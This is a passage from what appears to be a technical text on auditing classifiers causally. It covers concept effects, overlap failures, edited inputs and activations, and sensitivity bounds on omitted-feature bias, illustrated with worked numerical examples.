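An auditor can also test each edit and discard the bad ones. Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues (2026) automate this in *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs*. They want to map how a language model combines concepts when it classifies a text, which requires texts with many different combinations of concepts. To get them, they have the model edit a text in a chain of 11 steps, one concept at a time.

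After each edit, the model labels all the concepts in the new text. The procedure accepts the edit if the target concept has changed as intended and no more than one or two others have changed. Otherwise it prompts the model again, up to five times, stating which requirement the edit failed. If every attempt fails, it skips that concept.

The tolerance makes sense for their purpose, because changing one concept may naturally change another, but it's too loose for measuring a single concept's effect. Suppose a concept adds 0.05 to the score, and a quarter of the accepted edits also introduce another concept that adds 0.20. The estimate would be 0.05 + 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.10, twice the concept's isolated effect.

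The check also covers only the concepts on the list, and the same model edits, labels and judges the texts. Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues acknowledge that its errors may carry over from one step to the next, and they suggest human audits or agreement between several models. Labels from the model under study are reasonable if the question is how that model interprets a concept. If the question is about politeness as people understand it, the model could make the same mistake at every step, and the check could miss it.

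Discarding edits changes the set of texts being averaged, even when the check is strict and accurate. In the fundraising letters from the earlier section, optimism raises the score by 0.20 in letters that express positive emotion and lowers it by 0.05 in the rest. Suppose the language model can always add or remove optimism cleanly in the emotional letters, which are 60% of the collection. In the other letters it succeeds only 30% of the time. In the other 70% of cases, the optimistic version also expresses positive emotion, which makes the difference in scores 0.45.

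| Edits used | Estimated effect of optimism |
|---|---|
| all edits, including the bad ones | 0.24 |
| only the edits that pass the check | 0.16 |
| only the edits that pass, reweighted so that 60% of the letters are emotional | 0.10 |

The true isolated effect is 0.10. The check removes the side effect, but 83% of the letters that pass it are now emotional, and optimism has a larger effect in those. Reweighting corrects this if the auditor has kept a record of the rejected letters and labelled the feature that made them hard to edit.

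## Inputs outside the data distribution

An editing tool can put a car on a forest path, and a classifier will return a score for the edited image. Generated inputs therefore get around a failure of overlap, but they may be unlike any in the classifier's training data. How much this matters depends partly on why the collection lacks such inputs.

Zhu, Mitra and Roy (2021), in *Addressing Positivity Violations in Causal Effect Estimation using Gaussian Process Priors*, distinguish two kinds of positivity failure. In a *structural* failure, some group has no chance of receiving a treatment. If age and illness rule out a drug for certain patients, even an infinite dataset will contain no such patient who took it. In a *practical* failure, the chance is above zero but the dataset happens to include no one from the group who received the treatment. A study might include no men aged 35 to 45 who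 took the drug, although a few such men do take it.

Overlap fails structurally for "day" and "night" because they exclude each other. Cars on forest paths are more likely to be a practical failure. If one forest-path photo in a thousand shows a car, a collection of 200 such photos has an 82% chance of containing none, while a collection of 10,000 almost certainly contains some. Collecting more photos fixes a practical failure but not a structural one. Adjusting for the whole input also produces propensity scores of 0 and 1, but this is a separate problem that follows from the definition of a concept.

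Some inputs can also exist as files without describing anything in the world. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a medical model that uses both gender and pregnancy status. Shuffling pregnancy status among the patients makes men as likely as women to be recorded as pregnant, and the model must then score those records. Whether a pregnant man is an impossible combination depends on how the hospital defines gender in its records. Trans men can be pregnant, so the overlap failure may be practical in one hospital's database and structural in another's.

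### Four classifiers that agree on every real photo

Training adjusts a network until its scores fit the training photos. The network also returns scores for all other inputs, but training does not directly correct those scores.

Suppose a roadside camera takes photos of a street whose lamps come on automatically at dusk. Half of its photos show a dark sky and lit lamps, and the other half show a light sky and unlit lamps. Four classifiers score the photos for the label "night":

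| Photo | Share | A: uses only the sky | B: uses only the lamps | C: needs both | D: uses the sky, but less certain if the lamps don't match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dark sky, lamps lit | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| light sky, lamps unlit | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| dark sky, lamps unlit | 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| light sky, lamps lit | 0 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
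| **Effect of lit lamps** | | **0** | **0.80** | **0.40** | **0.20** |

The four classifiers have the same accuracy and training error, and the conditional difference for lamps is 0.80 for each. No test on the camera's own photos can distinguish them. Their concept effects differ because an intervention on the lamps also requires scores from the third and fourth rows. For C, the mean score is 0.50 with the lamps lit in every photo and 0.10 with them off in every photo.

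A measured effect can mix the influence of the concept with a reaction to an odd input, as it does for D. D's score moves towards 0.5 whenever the lamps don't match the sky. An auditor who edits the lamps creates this mismatch in half of the photos on each side of the comparison, and would report that lit lamps raise the score by 0.20. That figure is correct for D's scores, but it would be a mistake to conclude that D treats lit lamps as a sign of night. Some other mismatch, such as a dark sky over sunlit pavement, might have the same effect.

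### What both sides of the dispute assume

The dispute over such inputs began with models that take columns of data, such as age or income. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend setting inputs directly, even if this produces combinations that never occur. Their argument has three steps:

1. An algorithm's inputs cause its output. The true features of a person or object are separate from the values that someone enters into the algorithm, although the two usually coincide.
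2. The effect of an input is what happens to the output when someone sets that input and leaves the others alone. The others therefore keep their usual joint distribution: E[Y | do(X₁ = x₁)] = E[f(x₁, X₂, …, Xₙ)].
3. How the true features depend on each other is therefore irrelevant to the effect of an input, and so is whether the resulting combination could occur.

Their main evidence is a flaw in the alternative, which draws the other features from their distribution conditional on the one under study. They examine SHAP, a software package that attributes the gap between a model's prediction and its average prediction to the individual features. It uses Shapley values, which average a feature's contribution over all the orders in which features can be added. In their example, two binary features always have the same value and the model uses only the first. With conditional draws, the unused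 feature still receives half the credit.

The same happens with classifier A. A photo with a dark sky and lit lamps scores 0.90, which is 0.40 above the average. Conditional draws assign 0.20 of this to the lamps, even though A ignores them, while drawing the lamps and the sky independently assigns them 0. Janzing and colleagues point out that the SHAP software drew features independently as an approximation, because the conditional version was not easy to compute. They consider the approximation correct and its theoretical justification wrong, and warn others against "improving" it.

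Hooker and Mentch argue the opposite in three steps of their own:

1. Far from the training data, a model's output depends on how its learning method extrapolates.
2. When features are strongly correlated, methods that change one feature and leave the others alone give a lot of weight to these outputs.
3. The results therefore mislead people about which features matter and how.

Janzing and colleagues can accept the first two steps. In the lamp example, half of the scores in each average come from photos that the camera never takes. Those scores are an incidental result of training, but they are still the classifier's scores. The disagreement is about the third step and depends on what the analyst wants to know, because a measure that accurately describes a model's behaviour across all inputs can be misleading about its behaviour on realistic ones.

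An analyst can set a column of data to an exact value, but a photo has no column for a concept such as "lamps". To light the lamps in a photo, the editor must choose how bright they are and whether they illuminate the pavement, and the edit may leave artefacts. The difference between the original and edited photos' scores is always a fact about the classifier. To call it the effect of lamps, the auditor must also assume that the classifier is responding to the lamps and not to something else about the edit. That assumption is hardest to defend when the edited photo is unlike any real one.

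### Which inputs will the classifier meet?

One could reply to both sides that the right comparison depends on where the classifier will be used. Suppose the camera's owner installs the same classifiers in a town that turns off its street lamps at midnight, so that 30% of night photos there show unlit lamps. The average score of night photos is still 0.90 for A, but 0.84 for D and 0.66 for B and C. The scores for night photos with unlit lamps, which seemed to be mere extrapolation, now predict which classifiers will fail. If the classifiers stay on the original street and the lamps never break, A and B will give the same score to every photo.

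This settles the dispute only if the auditor knows what inputs to expect. The auditor may not know which towns will buy the camera, and an adversary could deliberately produce a strange photo. In those cases, the auditor has reason to measure effects on combinations absent from the data. But nobody could test every combination, and an average over all of them would mostly describe inputs that no one will ever submit. It makes more sense to choose plausible combinations, such as unlit lamps at night, and report their effects separately.

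Using only the original photos also has a drawback, because the effect of lamps can't be identified from them. The auditor should report this instead of the conditional difference, which is 0.80 even for the classifier that ignores lamps.

### What the experiments show

Hooker and Mentch's criticism applies to concept effects. It covers, among other methods, the partial dependence function, which sets one feature to the same value in every row of a dataset and averages the model's predictions. The difference between two such averages has the same form as an isolated effect with the remainder drawn from the whole collection.

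Hooker and Mentch tested these methods on simulated data with ten features. The outcome was a weighted sum of the features plus a little noise, so the correct importance of each feature was known. Features 1 to 5 each had a weight of 1, and feature 9 had a weight of 1.2. They trained random forests, which average many decision trees, and small neural networks on 2,000 observations each, then measured how much the error grew when they shuffled one feature at a time.

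When all features were independent, the rankings matched the weights. When features 1 and 2 had a correlation of 0.9, both kinds of model ranked them above features 3 to 5 and often above feature 9. Linear models gave the same ranking in both cases. Hooker and Mentch prove that a feature's shuffling importance in a linear model depends only on its coefficient and spread, so correlation affects it only through the fitted coefficients.

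A smaller simulation showed where the error comes from. The outcome depended on one feature and not on a second, which had a correlation of 0.9 with the first. The 200 training points lay along a diagonal, with almost none in the corners where one feature is high and the other low. Within the data, the forest's predictions followed the first feature. In the empty corners they also changed with the second, because each tree's prediction there averages the outcomes of training points that may come from either end of the diagonal. Neural networks' predictions, by contrast, varied much more from one trained network to the next in the corners than along the diagonal.

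Hooker and Mentch judge a measure against the equation that produced the data, and by that standard a measure that gives weight to the second feature is wrong. But the trained forest's predictions do depend on that feature in the corners, so the same measure is partly right about the forest. Hooker and Mentch's results show that shuffling is a poor way to learn about the world or about a model's behaviour on ordinary inputs, but they do not refute Janzing and colleagues' claim about the model as a function.

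Janzing and colleagues' experiments, which favor independent draws, have a similar limitation. They used linear functions of 3 and 10 correlated features, and linear models fitted to smartphone sensor data. Independent draws came closer than conditional draws to each feature's known contribution, but the paper defines that contribution as the feature's coefficient times its distance from its mean, which is what independent draws compute for a linear function. A linear function also has the same slope everywhere, so these tests could not have revealed a problem with extrapolation.

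Hooker and Mentch recommend measures that stay within the data, such as drawing a feature's new values conditionally on the others, or removing the feature and training a new model. The choice of measure mattered in data on hourly bicycle rentals, where temperature seemed important when they shuffled it for the existing model but quite unimportant when they retrained the model after shuffling. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, repeat the objection to unrestricted shuffling and propose three replacements, including a conditional measure.

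These measures capture something different from a concept effect, as classifier B shows. B uses only the lamps. If an auditor draws the lamps conditionally on the sky, the lamps never change, so the measured importance is zero. If the auditor removes the lamps from the photos and trains a new classifier, the new classifier can use the sky and will be just as accurate, so the importance is again zero. Both results correctly show that the lamps add no information beyond what the sky provides. This helps in deciding which data to collect, but it doesn't show how B uses the lamps.

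### Editing the activations instead of the input

Instead of editing photos, an auditor can edit the network's *activations*, the numbers its layers compute from an input. If some direction in these numbers represents the lamps, the auditor can change the activations along that direction and let the rest of the network run. This avoids visible artefacts, but it may create activations that no real input produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) note in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that some experiments multiply a feature's value by as much as 15.

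They first show that even modest edits can leave the natural range. Suppose a class's activations are pairs of numbers that fill a circle of radius 1. Taking the first number from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the circle. They prove that swaps like this always stay within the natural range only if that range contains every combination of the values that each number takes individually. This is the overlap requirement applied to activations. The camera's photos violate it too, since they include both skies and both lamp settings but only two of the four combinations.

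Grant and colleagues then tested three common methods on language models. One adds the average difference between two conditions to the activations. Another replaces activations with a reconstruction from a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes them using a small number of active features. The third swaps the part of the activations that a learned transformation associates with a variable. All three methods produced activations that were further from the natural ones than two sets of natural activations were from each other. Grant and colleagues stress that this does not by itself invalidate the methods.

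Their small worked example shows how an edit can mislead. A network has three internal units, whose outputs sum to its score for class A. There are two natural examples of each class. The edit adds the average difference between the classes to the activations of the class B examples.

| Activations | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| class A, example 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
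| class A, example 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| class B, either example | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| class B, example 1 after the edit | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| class B, example 2 after the edit | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Two thirds of the increase in average score from the edit comes through unit 3, which is inactive for every natural example. Grant and colleagues call this a hidden pathway. The edit still seems to reproduce the difference between the classes if we compare only average scores, because the edited examples average 0.375, exactly the same as real class A examples.

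They also report that the effect disappears if they first move the edited activations to the nearest point between the two class A examples, which they take as confirmation that leaving the natural range caused the effect. The test is weaker than it seems because both edited examples move to the midpoint between those two examples, which the network scores 0 even though it lies between two members of the class. The second edited example also got its score through unit 1, which real class A examples use.

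An edit may also seem harmless in one context and matter in another. In an extension of the example, another number represents the context. For natural examples, the network can switch to a third class only when that number exceeds 1.25. After the edit to the first example of class B, the network switches at 0.75. An auditor who tested only contexts below 0.75 would miss the change.

An edit that moves activations outside their natural range does not always matter. If the next layer multiplies the activations by a matrix W, and the edit adds a vector v with Wv = 0, the layer's output is unchanged. Such an edit cannot distort an estimate of the concept's effect on the final score, although it could distort a claim about what individual weights do.

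To keep edited activations closer to natural ones, Grant and colleagues add a penalty when they train the method that finds the relevant directions. The penalty grows with the distance between the edited activations and the average of natural activations that have the intended value of every variable. On a synthetic task with ten classes, training with the penalty alone reduced the distance between edited and natural activations from 0.032 to 0.007, and the edits still produced the intended output over 99% of the time. In further synthetic tests, directions learned on one group of classes also worked better on another group.

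Grant and colleagues acknowledge that a smaller distance does not rule out hidden pathways. The method also needs natural examples of the combination the edit is meant to produce. For the camera, these would be photos with a dark sky and unlit lamps. Without such examples, the penalty has no target, so it cannot make up for missing overlap.

### What each remedy estimates

The alternative to unusual inputs is to estimate a different effect, one that the available photos can support. Suppose a collection has three kinds of photo, and within each kind the presence of a car is unrelated to anything else that affects the score of a bicycle classifier:

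| Place | Share of photos | Photos that show a car | Effect of a car on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| city street | 0.40 | 95% | +0.02 |
| park road | 0.30 | 50% | +0.10 |
| forest path | 0.30 | none | not identified |

The effect over all photos depends on the missing number. Each of the usual remedies replaces this effect with another one or fills the gap with an assumption:

| Remedy | What the estimate describes | Effect |
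|---|---|---|
| keep only places where photos with and without cars both occur | city streets and park roads, in their usual proportions | +0.054 |
| trimming to propensity scores between 0.1 and 0.9 | park roads only | +0.100 |
| *overlap weights*: weight each place by p(1 − p), where p is the propensity score | mostly park roads, with a few city streets | +0.084 |
| effect among photos that have a car | mostly city streets | +0.043 |
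| extrapolation: assume forest paths are like park roads | all photos, if the assumption is right | +0.068 |

The first four do not estimate the effect over all photos, so their differences from it are not bias in the usual sense. Trimming gives the largest effect here only because cars matter most on park roads. It also drops the city streets, where the data could identify the effect, but only by relying on the few photos without cars.

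The effect among photos with a car is often the most useful of these for an auditor with an image editor. Estimating it requires only removing cars from photos that have them, and the collection does include car-free streets. Estimating the effect over all photos also requires adding cars to forest paths, so the result depends more on how the classifier responds to unusual inputs. However, the effect among photos with a car doesn't answer the question of someone planning to install the detector on a forest path.

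Both averages in a comparison must cover the same places. Hooker and Mentch consider limiting each prediction curve to plausible values and averaging only what remains, but they warn that this could attribute one feature's influence to another. Suppose photos without cars score 0.60 on city streets, 0.50 on park roads and 0.20 on forest paths, and cars occur only in the first two places. If an auditor averages the scores with a car over those two places and the scores without a car over all three, the difference is 0.61 − 0.45 = 0.16. The correct effect for the two places is 0.054. The forest photos lower only the average without a car, which brings back the confounding that the adjustment was meant to remove.

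Imai and Nakamura mention *clipping* alongside trimming and overlap weights. Clipping replaces extreme propensity scores with a limit such as 0.01 or 0.99. Unlike trimming, it keeps every photo in the estimate, but it can introduce a large bias. In the earlier example where cars appeared in 99.9% of bicycle photos and 0.1% of the others, clipping at these limits changes the inverse-probability estimate from 0.05 to 0.39. The rare bicycle photos without a car then get only a tenth of the weight they should. A doubly robust estimator can correct this, but only if its predicted scores are accurate. In Imai and Nakamura's simulations, the two-number summary needed clipping 45% of the time under strong confounding, even though separability held.

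The gap between a trimmed effect and the effect over all photos depends on the share of photos left out and on how much the effect differs for them. Huang (2024), in *Overlap Violations in External Validity*, breaks down the gap this way for experiments whose participants do not represent the wider population. One of her examples is a cash-grant programme in Uganda that enrolled only people who had completed an application. The experiment includes nobody with too little motivation to apply, so measuring motivation would not solve the problem.

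For the photos, suppose an auditor pastes cars onto forest paths and finds that the score falls by 0.20. The gap between the effect for the first two places and the effect for all three is then 0.30 × (0.054 + 0.20) = 0.076, so the overall effect is −0.022, which has the opposite sign from every estimate in the table. Whether −0.022 is more informative than +0.054 depends on whether cars will ever appear on forest paths, and on whether the classifier reacted to the cars or to the pasting.

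Zhu and colleagues argue that trimming and weighting suit structural failures, because there is no reason to estimate the effect of a treatment that a group can never receive. They consider extrapolation better for practical failures, where the missing cases belong to the population of interest. Their method puts a *Gaussian process* prior on the treatment effect, which assumes that similar cases have similar effects and becomes less certain as cases become less similar. Far from any treated case, the estimated effect returns to the prior mean of zero.

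Their formula for one treated and one untreated case shows how the uncertainty grows with the distance between them. Suppose the baseline score is known, the prior standard deviation of the effect is 0.20 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.02. Let one unit of distance be the scale over which effects vary under the prior. The standard deviation of the estimated effect for the untreated case is 0.02 if the two cases have identical features and 0.16 if they are one unit apart. At two units it is almost 0.20, so the treated case adds practically nothing to the prior.

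This reflects uncertainty better than a regression line that extends into empty regions with narrow confidence intervals, but it still assumes that the effect changes smoothly. In the table of places, assuming that forest paths resemble park roads gives an overall effect of 0.068. Assuming a straight-line trend in the number of buildings (two in city photos, one in park photos, none in forest photos) gives 0.092. Neither assumption predicts the fall of 0.20 when cars are pasted in. For a medical treatment, extrapolation may be the only option. With a classifier, the auditor can compute the score of an edited photo, so extrapolation is mainly useful when nobody can produce a realistic one.

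An auditor who trims should describe the inputs that remain, because "propensity scores between 0.1 and 0.9" gives readers very little idea of which ones they are. *Hierarchical Bias-Driven Stratification for Interpretable Causal Effect Estimation* (Ter-Minassian, Szlak and colleagues, 2024) uses a decision tree that repeatedly splits the data on the feature that differs most between treated and untreated cases. Where a resulting group has too few cases of either kind, the method gives no estimate and reports the features that define the group. For the photos, the tree could show that the estimate excludes forest paths. It can only use labelled features, though, so it could not identify this gap if the photos had no label for the type of place.

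## Checking the assumptions: controls, support tests and sensitivity bounds

An auditor who has estimated a concept's effect can look for evidence that an assumption behind the estimate is false. Some assumptions are much easier to contradict than others.

| Assumption | What can contradict it | What stays open if nothing does |
|---|---|---|
| all realizations of a concept value have the same effect | two realizations that get different scores | whether untested realizations differ |
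| overlap, given the labelled features | a group of inputs in which the concept is always present or always absent | whether overlap holds for unlabelled features |
| ignorability | an edit which shows that a feature outside W moves the score, if that feature also accompanies the concept | whether there is another such feature |
| the editor changes only the concept | new labels on the edited inputs | changes in features that have no label |

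Labels and average scores alone cannot show that ignorability fails. In the street example, two classifiers with opposite car effects produced the same four averages. The individual scores reveal more, since some photos with a bicycle and a car scored 0.96 and others 0.86. A deterministic classifier can score them differently only if they differ in something unlabelled. But the spread in scores doesn't show whether that unlabelled feature is more common in photos with cars.

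Generated inputs have the same limitation. Goyal and colleagues assume that hidden confounding is small and that their generator separates the concept from other concepts. They acknowledge that no statistical test can confirm this.

### Positive and negative controls

A control is a test case whose answer the auditor knows in advance. A positive control has an effect that any sound method should find, and a negative control has no effect. Goyal and colleagues ran one of each on the generator they had trained on coloured digits.

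For the positive control, they treated the digit itself as the concept. They used the generator to change the digit in each test image and averaged the absolute changes in the classifier's ten outputs. This average can be at most 0.2, which happens when the classifier moves all its confidence from one digit to another, so one output falls by 1, another rises by 1 and the other eight don't change. They measured 0.152, about three quarters of the maximum, and counted it as a pass. A much lower figure would have suggested that the generator had not learned how digits relate to images. But the digit and the colour are separate inputs to the generator, so the test doesn't show how well it handles colour, the concept they wanted to study.

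The negative control was a dummy concept, added to each image with probability 0.5 regardless of the digit. The estimated effect was 0.003, close to the expected zero. A generator that altered other parts of the image whenever the dummy label changed would probably have given a larger estimate. The test provides no evidence about confounding, though, because a dummy added at random is not correlated with any other feature, so even ConExp, the conditional difference, would be about zero.

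Goyal and colleagues say that failing these tests suggests the estimate is badly wrong, but passing them does not show that it is right. The image model from an earlier section, which also removed the bicycle from one photo in ten when asked to remove a car, could pass both tests and still give an estimate of 0.13 instead of 0.05 for the effect of cars.

A negative control can detect confounding only if the harmless concept is correlated with something that affects the score. An auditor can create such a concept by adding a small stamp to the corner of 90% of the bicycle photos and 10% of the others, after checking that stamping a photo does not change its score. ConExp for the stamp would be about 0.67, all of it due to bicycles, whereas a method that adjusts properly should return about zero. Passing this test shows that the method removes confounding by bicycles, but not that it would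 remove confounding by unlabelled streets.

A negative control can also fail because the classifier responds to something that should not matter. Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues asked language models which of two answers to a question was better, and swapping the order of the answers changed the verdict in over 30% of cases. The researchers therefore presented every pair in both orders.

### Support checks

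An auditor can check overlap by predicting the concept from the features in W, plotting the resulting propensity scores separately for inputs with and without the concept, and looking for scores close to 0 or 1.

Imai and Nakamura recommend this plot of propensity scores as a check on separability. In their simulations, it worked for their own deconfounder method. When separability held, the scores of biographies with and without the concept had similar distributions, mostly far from zero. When it failed, the scores of biographies without the concept clustered near zero.

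The plot was less useful for Gui and Veitch's two-number summary. Extreme scores appeared under strong confounding whether or not separability held, so they did not indicate which problem was present. Imai and Nakamura conclude that extreme scores may not be a reliable diagnostic for that method.

A plot without extreme scores is weak evidence because the scores depend on what the auditor put into W. If W is empty in the car example, every photo has a propensity score of 0.5. The plot looks ideal, but the estimate is 0.69 instead of 0.05.

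Imai and Nakamura also use the *independence-of-support score*, which Wang and Jordan proposed in 2024. The support of a variable is the set of values it can take. Two variables have independent support if every value of one can occur with every value of the other, even if some combinations are rare. After standardization, the score runs from 0 to 1, and Imai and Nakamura interpret it as the fraction of the range by which the support would have to shift for overlap to be perfect. For example, if a deconfounder is a single number between 0 and 1, and impolite emails cover the whole range but polite emails cover only 0.2 to 1, the score is 0.2.

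The score detects missing combinations but not rare ones. It would be 1 for the roadside camera's photos, where lamps are lit exactly when the sky is dark. It would be 0 if cars appeared in 99.9% of bicycle photos and 0.1% of the others, because all four combinations occur, but the propensity plot would reveal the poor overlap. Because the score ignores how often a value occurs, a single mislabelled email can also lower it sharply.

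In the experiment with real ratings of candidates' biographies, the score was 0.10 for the deconfounder and 0.41 for the methods based on BERT, the language model used for the two-number summary. Imai and Nakamura infer that separability is much more likely to fail for the BERT-based methods. Both approaches used the same biographies, however, so the gap comes from the summaries they learned and doesn't show whether a military background can vary independently of the rest of a biography. There is no agreed threshold below which a score is safe.

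### Checking the edits

When the estimate comes from edited inputs, the auditor can relabel each input after the edit to see how often the target concept changed and how often other concepts changed with it. If the auditor knows roughly how much those other concepts affect the score, they can also work out how much of the estimate comes from them. In the image model example, 10% of edits remove a bicycle, and a bicycle adds 0.80 to the score, so 0.08 of the estimated 0.13 comes from lost bicycles.

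Finding no side effects in a sample only puts an upper limit on how common they could be. If an auditor checks 200 edits and no bicycle has disappeared, the true rate of disappearance could still be as high as about 1.5%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, the missing bicycles would add at most 0.012 to the estimated effect of cars.

Labels also miss changes to any concept that isn't on the list. Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues illustrate their editing procedure with a patient who writes, "I feel a strong headache that gets worse in the light." A possible edit to remove sensitivity to light is "I feel a strong headache since this morning." This edit could pass their check on the other concepts, but it also adds when the headache began, which is not among the concepts they extracted for this task. A classifier that distinguishes migraine from flu might well use that information.

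Two further checks need no labels. The auditor can ask the editor to rewrite a text without changing its substance and see whether the score changes. The auditor can also compare several wordings of the same change, as in the earlier test of treatment-variation irrelevance, or have different editors make the change. If the editors' versions get different scores, either the score depends on how the change is made or at least one editor changed something else.

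Imai and Nakamura suggest a test that combines editing with adjustment. A person or a language model alters only the concept in the original texts, the analyst repeats the whole estimation on the altered texts, and the new estimate should be close to the original one. Human readers would have to rate the altered texts, but a classifier can score them immediately.

If the estimate from the edited texts differs from the estimate from the original adjustment, either the edits changed something else or the adjustment missed a feature. The two might also share an error, even if they agree. In the fundraising letters, an auditor who had not labelled positive emotion would estimate the effect of optimism as 0.325. Edits by a language model that adds positive emotion to optimistic letters as often as real writers do would give the same figure, although the effect of optimism alone is 0.10.

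### Bounding the bias from an omitted feature

Lin and colleagues ask how large the bias from omitted features could be. They adapt a bound by Chernozhukov and colleagues, whose work concerns omitted variables in causal machine learning more generally. The bound uses two quantities that an auditor can estimate:

σ² = E[(Y − g(C, W))²]

ν² = E[γ(C, W)²]

Here g(C, W) is the mean score of inputs with a given concept value and given features. The first quantity, which they call *fidelity*, is therefore the average squared error of the predicted score. The weight γ is the one each input gets in the inverse-propensity formula, 1/P(C = 1 | W) with the concept and −1/P(C = 0 | W) without it. They call the second quantity *overlap*. Despite these names, smaller values are better for both. The bound is

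|estimate − true effect| ≤ σ · ν · C_Y · C_D

The auditor has to choose C_Y² and C_D². C_Y² is the share of the remaining variance in the score that the omitted features would explain, so it cannot exceed 1. C_D² is the proportional increase in ν² if W included the omitted features, and it has no upper limit. C_Y = 1 is the natural cautious choice for a deterministic classifier because all of the remaining variance comes from the input, whereas with human readers part of it comes from differences between readers.

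The street example illustrates the bound. The auditor adjusted for bicycles and estimated the effect of cars as +0.05, but the true effect is −0.03.

| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| σ² | variance in the score due to streets: 0.10² × 0.9 × 0.1 | 0.0009 |
| ν² | 1 / (0.9 × 0.1) | 11.1 |
| σν | 0.03 × 3.33 | 0.10 |
| C_Y | streets explain all the remaining variance | 1 |
| C_D | including streets raises ν² from 11.1 to 68.8: √(57.7 / 11.1) | 2.28 |
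| bound on the bias | 0.10 × 1 × 2.28 | 0.23 |

The effect therefore lies between −0.18 and +0.28. The actual bias is 0.08, well inside the bound, which assumes the worst possible alignment between a feature's influence on the score and its association with the concept. When the auditor also leaves out bicycles, the additional bias is 0.64, the maximum the bound allows for them.

Lin and colleagues summarize the result with a *robustness value*, |estimate / (σν)|, which is the value of C_Y · C_D at which the bound first includes an effect of zero. Here it is 0.05 / 0.10 = 0.5, far below the 2.28 that streets reach, so we can't be confident that the effect is positive.

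An auditor who doesn't know about streets cannot calculate 2.28. Lin and colleagues suggest calibrating the scale by leaving out a known feature and measuring how much explanatory power is lost. Leaving out bicycles gives C_Y · C_D = 1.32, so a feature as strong as bicycles could shift the estimate by 0.13 in either direction, for a range of −0.08 to +0.18. This range happens to contain the true effect, although streets are stronger than bicycles on this scale. In general, the strength of a known feature does not limit the strength of an unknown one.

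### Why a richer description can help or hurt

Adding features to W usually lowers σ², because the score becomes easier to predict, and raises ν², because the concept does too. The bound depends on the product. In the street example, the gain in fidelity outweighs the loss of overlap:

| Features in W | σ² | ν² | σν | Estimated effect of cars | Robustness value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.0585 | 4 | 0.48 | +0.69 | 1.43 |
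| bicycles | 0.0009 | 11.1 | 0.10 | +0.05 | 0.50 |
| bicycles and streets | 0 | 68.8 | 0 | −0.03 | unlimited |

The loss of overlap can also be greater. If the auditor recorded parking meters, which tend to stand near cars but which this classifier ignores, ν² would rise and σ² would stay the same. The estimate would become less precise without becoming less biased. A language model's representation of a text contains thousands of numbers, and many of them may likewise be correlated with the concept but ignored by the classifier.

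The table also shows why a robustness value alone should not be used to choose between estimates. It measures how much further confounding would reverse an estimate's sign, not how close the estimate is to the truth. The worst estimate, +0.69, has a higher robustness value than +0.05 because a large confounded effect takes a lot of further confounding to reverse.

The bound also assumes overlap given everything else that matters in the input, including what the auditor omitted. The camera with automatic street lamps violates this assumption. Classifier A uses only the sky, but an auditor with no label for the sky can predict its scores perfectly from the lamps. So σ² is 0, and the bound on the bias is zero for any finite C_D. But the estimated effect of the lamps is 0.80 and the true effect is zero, so the actual bias is 0.80.

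Lin and colleagues ran a test on Amazon reviews with generated "helpful" votes. As they used more word categories to describe the rest of a review, σ² fell, ν² rose and the robustness value increased, but the estimates improved little or not at all between two and about five categories.

In a second version, the votes were a non-linear function of the categories, and small neural networks estimated the effects. For internet slang, the robustness value stayed about level up to six categories and then fell sharply. The estimate started to move away from the true effect at the same point, although its confidence interval still contained the true effect. Lin and colleagues suggest that six categories may be the best description for estimating that effect, even though the votes depended on all ten.

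Their second experiment used Reddit posts by people taking the weight-loss drugs semaglutide or tirzepatide. The outcome was whether the person had lost more than 5% of their starting weight, and the benchmark was a clinical trial of the two drugs. Here the text described the patient, and they compared several ways of turning it into features, from word lists to language-model representations.

Every estimate had a 95% confidence interval that included both the trial's result and zero, so the experiment could not establish which description was best. Almost all the estimates had the same sign as the trial's. SenteCon-Empath, which applies a word-list structure on top of a language model, gave the estimate closest to the trial's result. It also had one of the two highest robustness values, along with a set of seven attributes, such as health conditions, that a language model had extracted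 from the posts. MiniLM, a language-model representation, came almost as close but had only a middling robustness value because its overlap was poor.

Overlap differed even among representations with the same number of features. MPNet's had a much larger ν² than BERT's or RoBERTa's. Compressing the MPNet and RoBERTa representations to 200 numbers improved their overlap and moved both estimates inside the trial's confidence interval. Some estimates of ν² were negative, which is impossible for an average of squares, and Lin and colleagues attribute this to noise. The trial enrolled people with type 2 diabetes, so even a correct estimate for Reddit users might differ from the trial's result.

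They then tested the SenteCon-Empath estimate by removing information. Removing the categories for movement, science, exercise or healing, one at a time, left the lower bound well above zero. Masking the drug names, body weights and words like "gain" and "loss" in the posts had a much larger effect, but the lower bound stayed positive. They call the estimate robust though noisy. But the bound covers only bias in the point estimate, and sampling error alone leaves the sign of the effect uncertain.

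### One audit from start to finish

Suppose a company asks an auditor whether its scam filter responds to politeness. The auditor can run the filter on any text and has a large sample of the company's mail, labelled for politeness and for whether the email asks for payment. The auditor wants to estimate the average change in score from making an email polite and leaving the rest unchanged. The polite wordings are the three from the earlier example, in the same proportions, so 2% of the polite versions use "kindly".

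In this invented example, polite emails score 0.16 lower than the others. Polite emails ask for payment less often, and after adjusting for that the difference is 0.04. The auditor then runs the checks:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| positive control: rewrite ordinary emails as obvious scams | score rises by 0.70 |
| negative control: a harmless footer, mostly on emails that don't ask for payment | −0.13 unadjusted, 0.00 adjusted |
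| propensity scores given payment requests | 0.3 and 0.7 |
| independence of support | all four combinations occur |
| hand-labelling 300 edited emails | politeness changed in all, payment requests in none |
| rewriting emails with no change of substance | score unchanged |
| three polite wordings, compared with the plain version | 0, −0.08 and +0.25; weighted average −0.01 |

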